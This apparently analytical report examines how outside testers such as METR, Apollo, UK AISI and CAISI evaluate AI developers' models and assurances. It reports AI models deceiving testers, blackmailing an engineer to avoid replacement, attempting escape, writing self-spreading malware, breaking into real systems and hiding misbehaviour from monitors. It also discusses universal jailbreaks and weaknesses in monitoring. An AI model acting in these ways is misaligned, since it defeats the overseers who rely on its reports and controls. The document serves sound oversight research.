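Placing outside evaluators inside a company is a smaller burden for the company than for the evaluators. The company has to vet and supervise them and set aside some of its engineers' time, much as it does for new employees. Standard contracts and a single liaison officer would reduce the work. An undetected weakness can be far more expensive, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But few evaluation organisations have people who can do this work, and those they place inside one company cannot test other models before release. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should help, though it takes time to train experienced evaluators.

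The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators who eat lunch with a company's engineers every day may grow close to them, become reluctant to criticise them, and hope to work for the company later. METR had already admitted that its need for good relationships with companies influenced some of its judgement calls in earlier evaluations, which involved much less daily contact.

Other industries also try to keep inspectors from growing too close to the companies they inspect. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at each power plant and rotates them. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, and also suggest that an embedded team's conclusions be reviewed by teammates who work elsewhere. Rotation removes people just as they begin to understand a company's systems.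 Few people have the necessary skills, so a ban on anyone with ties to an AI company would exclude many of the best candidates. The outside review seems the best option, because it has few drawbacks and the reviewers have not spent months with the staff they are assessing.

### What the companies have done since

METR and Redwood Research returned to OpenAI for a longer exercise, which METR reported on 22 October. One employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR's list of publications, which runs to early November, includes no report from the kind of permanent team at Anthropic that Amodei promised. Another organisation may be providing the team, or the team may have started work but not published anything.

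On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations differ in what they will study and who will hear their results.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which is why Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned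 it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for an assessor to work for a possible buyer.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised the choice of organisations, but argued that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, agreed. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

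This restriction matters for escalation as well as for research. An engineer who thinks managers have ignored a warning is unlikely to tell an evaluator if the company must know about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The fourth organisation, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has published the clearest process for raising disagreements with the company's leadership. Its staff were due to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that disagreements about access or redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee.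 If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

The directors will have a full outside report that management has not edited, which OpenAI's general rules do not guarantee. The published terms do not require the committee to reply, or a release to wait while the committee considers the report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

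## What do developers change after testers report a problem?

Even when a tester's report reaches the right people, the developer decides how to respond. In publicly documented cases, developers have mostly improved their own tests or repaired the particular safeguard that failed. Cases where a report clearly delayed a release are much harder to find.

The most detailed record concerns gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments before the release and later published its most urgent recommendations, with OpenAI's response to each.

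### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI would not be able to withdraw gpt-oss or add safeguards once people had downloaded it, so its researchers trained a copy the way a well-funded attacker might, to see how dangerous someone could make it. METR examined the experiment's method to help OpenAI judge whether an attacker could push the model past the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cybersecurity.

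The other reviewers were SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

OpenAI set narrow limits on what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either a further test or a way to draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited ideas for reducing the risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the experiment assumed,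 or a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively for its own work and then published the result.

Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on releases.

Several of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten human experts on all four of OpenAI's biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on this test could decide whether OpenAI classed it as High. METR wanted to know that the test was sound and that OpenAI had trained the model hard enough for it.

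### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, which had overestimated models' performance, and ran all the models on the new version. It also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Its paper described the imagined attacker more precisely, as someone with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The paper also reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

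In its remaining elicitation request marked as urgent, METR asked for graphs showing whether the model did better on biology and cybersecurity tests when it could use more computing power to answer. OpenAI says it added graphs for both subjects. METR pointed to a graph for only one test but still counted the recommendation as implemented, so its scoring was fairly generous.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
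|---|---|---|
| Drawing out stronger performance | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Reducing the risk | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI adopted most of the testers' suggestions for getting stronger performance from the model, but only a third of those for further tests. This may be partly because a new test takes more work. A company can add data to a training run it has already planned, but a new test needs questions, a marking scheme and human experts to compare the model with. OpenAI added one new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and set three questions on each, and 12 other experts answered the questions to provide a human score.

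According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than METR did. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR counts as only partly addressed.

OpenAI had explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but it described the overall decision as "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not reveal the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without that information, an outsider can check the test scores but not whether they justify concluding that the model is below High. METR suggested that companies needing to revise their thresholds could show them to outside reviewers before each round of testing.

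### What OpenAI declined

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent, and published its reasons for declining the other three urgent ones. Those three probably did not come from METR, which considered all six of its own urgent requests at least partly addressed.

One recommendation was to let the model attempt every task several times and keep the best result. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this work and expected to learn little more from repeating every test. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured an ability that the other tests missed. The last was to estimate how well an open model could answer questions that a closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely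 refused its harmless-looking test questions, so the estimate would show little about real malicious requests.

These are reasonable technical answers that a reviewer could dispute. OpenAI also told METR why it declined the less urgent recommendations, but neither organisation's published account includes those reasons.

The review did not change OpenAI's conclusion, but METR's recommendations left it better supported. The Safety Advisory Group judged gpt-oss to be below High even with the extra training. METR determined which recommendations OpenAI had implemented by reading the published paper and OpenAI's replies, without testing the model. SecureBio did test the retrained version and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open model, but was less reliable than o3.

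### Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Apollo gave Anthropic a much blunter warning in 2025, after testing an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. The checkpoint used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept lying when questioned afterwards. It tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying the checkpoint "either internally or externally".

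Anthropic had already seen much of the same behaviour. It thought the main cause was that the checkpoint followed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before a conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests used such prompts to tell the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, honest assistant.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this fully explained the problem, and it had to change the training in several ways to fix it. In one of its tests, the system prompt told Claude to run a deceptive product, such as a medical advice app that sold sham treatments. Early checkpoints almost always complied, but the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

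Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It believed the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market, based largely on similar scenarios in its own automated tests. Readers could not independently check this. Anthropic's written reply did not address Apollo's advice against using the checkpoint inside the company.

A second round by Apollo would have been useful, because a fault as obvious as obeying almost any system prompt can hide subtler ones. Anthropic thought this fault explained Apollo's results "largely but not entirely". Its own tests showed that Claude Opus 4 could still behave badly under pressure. In one fictional scenario, the model could either accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer responsible. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic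 had also noticed that the model would usually continue an escape from the company's servers if it believed one was already under way. Anthropic added training against this so late that the behaviour was still largely present in the release version.

Apollo already had the tests, so rerunning them would have taken much less work than designing them. But Anthropic was still changing the model late in training, which may have left little time to rerun them.

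Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for releasing models with late or missing model cards.

### Fixing faults in ChatGPT

In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. These were partly ordinary security vulnerabilities, which a company can often fix by changing its software. Changing how a model behaves usually takes more training, followed by new tests to see what else has changed.

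OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) does not mention whether CAISI tried its attack again after the fix. Checking would have been easy because the attack had worked about half the time. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of five failures in a row would have been 0.5^5, or about 3%. For a fault that appears in only 1% of runs, a tester would need about 345 runs in a row without the fault to be equally confident that a fix had an effect.

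UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards that summer is better evidence of successful repairs, because UK AISI attacked the system again after OpenAI changed it. Some of its reports revealed gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI closed these gaps, changed how it enforced some of its policies and trained its filters further. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks as a test set to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

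According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off many alerts. OpenAI had switched off account bans for them and let them read the monitoring model's reasoning. An ordinary attacker would have had neither advantage, and OpenAI would probably have banned their account before they finished developing the attack.

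### Jailbreaks that keep coming back

The next year, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI gave it to test had a configuration problem. OpenAI published the card on 23 April without that verification.

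OpenAI also reported that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found. But those testers may have used quite different methods from UK AISI's, and the result does not show how long a skilled team would have needed to find a new jailbreak.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July 2026, over several rounds. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and they did not seem to make the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

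Four private firms had been attacking the same safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. This is compatible with UK AISI's less encouraging forecast, because a company can block every jailbreak it knows about while skilled testers continue to find new ones within hours.

One of OpenAI's own experiments shows how narrow a successful fix can be. With the product's blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when attacked with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search. It completed 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them against that jailbreak. The fix stopped the jailbreak on those tasks, but the experiment did not measure what an attacker could do by adapting it.

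A good retest therefore repeats the original attack and then gives the testers time to work around the fix. It should also check for side effects, since a filter that stops a jailbreak can also block a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI said its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users. It let those users retry blocked requests on less capable models.

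Testing can continue after launch, and OpenAI said it would do more testing of GPT-5.6 with UK AISI. This is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can update the filters at any time, but it would not have worked for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released publicly.

### Delayed releases

The clearest case of outsiders changing a release in 2026 involved the US government. OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities. At their request, it first released a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that OpenAI had postponed the wider launch after officials raised concerns about cybersecurity. The postponement lasted a matter of weeks. Neither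 account attributes the delay to a particular test result from CAISI or anyone else.

The following month, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of its own tests. The company said that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and its safety framework required stronger safeguards before development continued at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

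OpenAI's framework specified in advance what the company must do if a model might be that dangerous. Anthropic seems to have had no such rule for responding to Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, and it was free to decide how much more evidence it needed. Outside findings would have more influence if the developer agreed before testing which results would stop a release and whose tests would count.

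Outside testers may also have contributed to the two delays that OpenAI's board committee requested.

### How much of this was due to the testers?

There are only a few of these cases, and the developers wrote most of the accounts. METR wrote its own account of the gpt-oss review, but its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication. Companies have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed in a day than a warning they ignored. OpenAI's adoption of about half of METR's recommendations is therefore a poor guide to how companies usually respond.

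It is also hard to know what the companies would have done without the reports. Anthropic had itself noticed most of the problems with Claude Opus 4 and would probably have tried to fix them anyway. OpenAI lists the extra training on protocol mistakes among its responses to the gpt-oss reviewers, but Wallace and colleagues write that they added it because their first experiments had shown that the model was weakest at protocol debugging. OpenAI may have had both reasons for adding it.

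The testers' influence is clearest where they reported a specific fault that the company had missed, such as the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent or the configuration gaps UK AISI found. Testing may also have an unrecorded influence, if developers fix problems early because they know outsiders will look for them.

A comparison of a company's plans before and after a review would be better evidence than either side's recollection. METR originally included a small comparison in its account of gpt-oss. Its discussion of the criteria for High pointed out differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential.

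## What assurances do developers give, and can testers rely on them?

Outside testers can attack a model and count its failures, but they usually have to ask the developer how it trained the model, what its own staff have found and what will happen to the next model. A *developer assurance* is a statement about the model or the company's conduct that the developer asks a tester to rely on. METR has published enough of its reasoning to show which of its conclusions depend on these assurances being true.

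### Four kinds of assurance

The easiest assurance to check is that the developer has fixed a problem, because the tester can attack the system again. Testers don't always get the time and access to do this, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without a retest by Apollo.

Statements about training are harder to check. A developer might say it never rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, and the model might behave the same in a short test either way. Better evidence would come from the code that assigned rewards, the list of training data and interviews with the engineers who ran the training, but outsiders rarely have access to any of these.

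Developers also promise that safeguards will be in place at release, as OpenAI did when it told Labenz that it would not release GPT-4 in the form he first tested. A tester can check this on launch day by sending harmful requests to the public product. But a safeguard can fail later or have a gap that nobody has noticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, and revised its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks. Regular tests after launch would be better evidence than a single check before it.

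The remaining kind of assurance is a promise to hold back later models if they are unsafe. Testers cannot confirm it by testing the current model. OpenAI's staff gave Labenz a weak version when they told him there was a plan for future models but they could not describe it. A stronger version would include written conditions, someone outside management who could enforce them, and a record of the company obeying them when that was expensive. OpenAI's decision to slow its work on Astra counts in its favour here.

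Developers can change even written conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both updated since the previous report in February. The new thresholds may be better, but a tester who had relied on the old ones would need to check what the company can now do under them.

### METR's assurance checklist

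METR began asking for assurances systematically when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Later that year, METR published a table of the assurances behind its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. The table listed METR's five main assumptions, each with a summary of what OpenAI had told METR about it.

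| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information or make the test misleading in some other way | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities. There was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training. There was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
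| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the main results. OpenAI had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy chances to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
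| METR's forecast for the next six months rested on reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and had assumed they were true.

Several of these assurances could be accurate and still leave a problem undiscovered. A company that applies no direct pressure to a model's reasoning may still apply indirect pressure, because a model that learns to write acceptable answers may start to write acceptable reasoning too. OpenAI's statement about contradictory evidence covers only what its staff knew. The assurance about monitoring refers to GPT-5's reasoning, although METR was testing a later model. This may be shorthand or a narrower claim than METR needed. Readers learn only that OpenAI gave METR some information for the forecast.

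### What would fail if a statement were false

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon become capable enough to contribute to an AI takeover. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, and its true ability is not much higher.
2. If current trends continue, OpenAI's models will stay below 20 hours for the next six months.
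3. Models below 20 hours are unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to get and defend the resources they would need to operate without humans.
4. Models that can do neither are unlikely to bring about a takeover.

METR concluded that OpenAI's models posed a very low risk of takeover over those six months, provided the trend did not break suddenly.

Most of OpenAI's statements support the measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. If training had taught the model to hide its abilities, or if OpenAI had withheld a technique that made it much stronger, the true time horizon could be well above that. METR's forecast starts from the measured figure, so it would also be too low. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. If the true time horizon were one and a half times the measured one, and the forecast rose in proportion, the worst case would be about 20 hours.

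METR's own checks produced changes nearly that large. Its estimate rose by 42% when it counted cheating as success, and by 28% when it left out seven faulty tasks. METR judged that neither change would affect its conclusion.

An error only in the confidential information about future development would have invalidated METR's forecast, but not its measurement of the existing model. A false statement about the model's role inside OpenAI would have mattered more, because a model that helped to run evaluations could have tampered with the evidence about itself, and a model in charge of security could have caused serious harm without either of the abilities METR was looking for. METR had left most sabotage of this kind out of the assessment, partly because assessing it convincingly might have required working much more closely with OpenAI.

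The claim that models below 20 hours pose little risk depends on METR's judgement rather than on anything OpenAI told it. METR had found that AI agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on programming tests. Some could solve hard problems that take a person an hour, yet made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

If an assurance were false, METR's conclusion would be unsupported but not necessarily wrong. METR later estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 6 hours by its usual method, well within the forecast. This suggests the forecast was reasonable, but it could have come true even if one of OpenAI's statements was false.

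METR also read the model's reasoning itself and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. It thought the model probably could not have misled it badly without leaving traces, but called its evidence for this weak. It also saw limited signs that the reasoning contained less of the non-standard language it had noticed in GPT-5's. Such a change could have a harmless explanation, but it is a good reason to ask the developer again whether anything in training affected how the model writes its reasoning.

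### Honest mistakes

A developer can give testers a false assurance without lying. Suppose engineers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and a configuration mistake applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model might stop mentioning its shortcuts but keep taking them.

Until someone noticed the mistake, an employee could sincerely tell a tester that training had put no pressure on the model's reasoning. A tester who read the reasoning to check this might be falsely reassured, because fewer of the model's shortcuts would appear there. To discover the problem, the tester would have to compare what the model did with what it wrote, or inspect the training.

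In July 2026, Anthropic mistakenly undercounted the cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases on 30 July. All three models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

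The fourth break-in happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was still true, since the break-in had happened during a test, but neither organisation knew about the break-in at the time, and it would have been relevant to the review. Anthropic found the missing transcripts just by preparing its records for an outsider, before METR had examined them.

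### Written questionnaires

By 2026 METR was using a longer questionnaire, which it had developed for its pilot study of AI agents inside four companies. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated its answers to the main claims.

METR can compare written answers across companies more easily than conversations, and can use them to ask what has changed since the last model. If an answer proves false, METR has a record of what the company said and when. But the company still decides how to answer, and a questionnaire gives the tester no way to check the answers.

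METR's conclusions have also come to depend more on these answers. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's statements mostly supported a measurement METR had made itself. METR (2026) based its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, and also on what it knew about earlier models and trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's abilities and the controls on it, and an interview with an employee who follows AI's effect on research. METR had 10 business days of access and ran a few tests only to complement this material.

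Relying on Anthropic's data may have been sensible, since no outsider could have run 212 benchmarks properly in that time. But an error in that data could have affected the result more than an error in METR's tests. Embedded assessments could help catch such errors, because evaluators inside a company can compare its answers with its records. A METR team began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

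### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The argument breaks the main conclusion into smaller claims so that a reviewer can see what each one depends on and challenge the weakest.

Anthropic's risk reports take this form. The August 2026 report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Another is that, if they do, Anthropic's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

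The remaining danger depends on both claims. It is *p* × (1 − *m*), where *p* is the probability of hidden misalignment and *m* is the probability that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe. With invented figures of 2% for *p* and 60% for *m*, the remaining danger is 0.8%. If *p* were actually 10%, it would be 4%. When the precautions are only somewhat likely to work, most of the reassurance has to come from evidence that the misalignment isn't there.

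Anthropic offers four lines of evidence for its assurances: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Suppose each had a one in three chance of missing a real problem. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it once in 81 cases. But if all four shared one weakness, the chance could be as high as one in three.

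The new results and Anthropic's good experience with earlier models may well share a weakness, since both could be misleading if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), examines figures for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

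### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In its first review, it agreed with the company that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic showed METR drafts of that report with and without the passages it planned to remove from the public version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

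METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, contains the most detailed record of a tester examining a developer's assurances. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic described eight ways the model might commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, and argued that each added little risk. METR agreed about five of them, mostly agreed about the other three, and accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion.

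METR was less satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, but METR said it was "uncertain" about this. The model had cheated and misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, so they might have missed other things. METR also thought the model could probably recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial.

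METR's other major objection concerned the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its own employees, which METR did not trust to detect a dangerous new ability. METR wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not complete.

Private exchanges with Anthropic changed some of METR's opinions. METR had worried that training might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for this, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them but that staff had done basic checks on those. METR then downgraded the problem from significant to minor. It dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research.

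A developer's openness about its mistakes can also make a tester more cautious about its other work. Anthropic admitted flaws in its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. After this, METR was slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

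METR asked for deeper study of whether the model recognised tests and whether it could disguise misaligned reasoning. It also wanted Anthropic to add a missing assumption to its list, that no other AI company used Claude on a large scale, because the report's argument about sabotage at those companies would be much weaker if one did.

Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR (2026) published its opinions of both versions and said it would publish another if changes in the final public text affected them. This helps guard against a common problem with assurances, since a company may promise a correction and then publish something slightly different.

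METR used the same procedure in May for the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, and again expected the company to update the public text (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high.

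In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Two more reviews followed the report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not used it.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to go on. Anthropic suggested minor changes, but none altered the reviewers' conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the report's methodology. Without access to the underlying records, reviewers can find gaps in an argument but can't check whether the facts in it are true.

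METR had much more information for the November review, including extensive private data and a non-public version of the report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

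This disagreement matters for any promise to hold back dangerous models, because such a promise takes effect only when someone decides that a model has crossed the threshold. Here, two organisations with access to much of the same information could reasonably have reached different answers. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra read Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

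Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of the company's AI R&D, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so the public has a second opinion on Anthropic's assurances but has to take much of it on trust too.

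Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies' safety claims are ready for auditing. Cotra argues that most are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should instead form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators.

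The objection is stronger against broad conclusions, such as "the risk is very low", than against specific statements. An evaluator with access to the training code could check, for example, whether a penalty applied to a model's reasoning. METR could notice the missing assumption about other companies' use of Claude only because Anthropic had listed the assumptions it was relying on. A safety case can therefore help evaluators find what to investigate, even when nobody can yet verify all of it.

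### Is visible misbehaviour reassuring?

METR has also argued that a model's bad behaviour can make a developer's assurances more believable. OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving fairly openly, so METR inferred that the company would probably also detect worse behaviour, such as a model systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developer's goals.

METR credited OpenAI with avoiding training models to change what they wrote in their reasoning, extensively monitoring the models' use inside the company, and sharing incidents with METR. Sharing incidents is good evidence of candour, because a company that volunteers embarrassing incidents is more believable when it says it knows of nothing worse.

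But a company's record of catching careless misbehaviour is weak evidence of how often it misses concealed misbehaviour. Suppose two companies each have 100 careless incidents, and the second also has ten concealed ones. If monitoring at both companies catches 90% of careless incidents and 10% of concealed ones, the first will detect 90 incidents on average and the second 91. An evaluator who saw only those totals could not tell which company had the concealed incidents.

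The argument also relies on one of the assurances it is meant to support. Sol's openness is reassuring only if OpenAI had left its reasoning alone in training, and a company could be sincerely wrong about this. Detecting misbehaviour also does not ensure that a developer can prevent it. Within about two weeks of METR's report, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

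METR treated visible misbehaviour as reassuring, so it accepted that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying. But a model that had really improved would also show fewer faults, and it would be wrong to penalise the developer for that. The evaluator therefore needs to know why the faults disappeared. The improvement would be easier to believe if the developer had changed the exercises that rewarded cheating than if the model had only stopped mentioning the cheating.

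Testers can also measure the monitoring directly by acting out misbehaviour and checking how much of it the developer catches. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Nothing suggests that Sol had used them, but they weaken the inference METR had drawn in June. The same month, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour and that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, according to METR's *Updates*.

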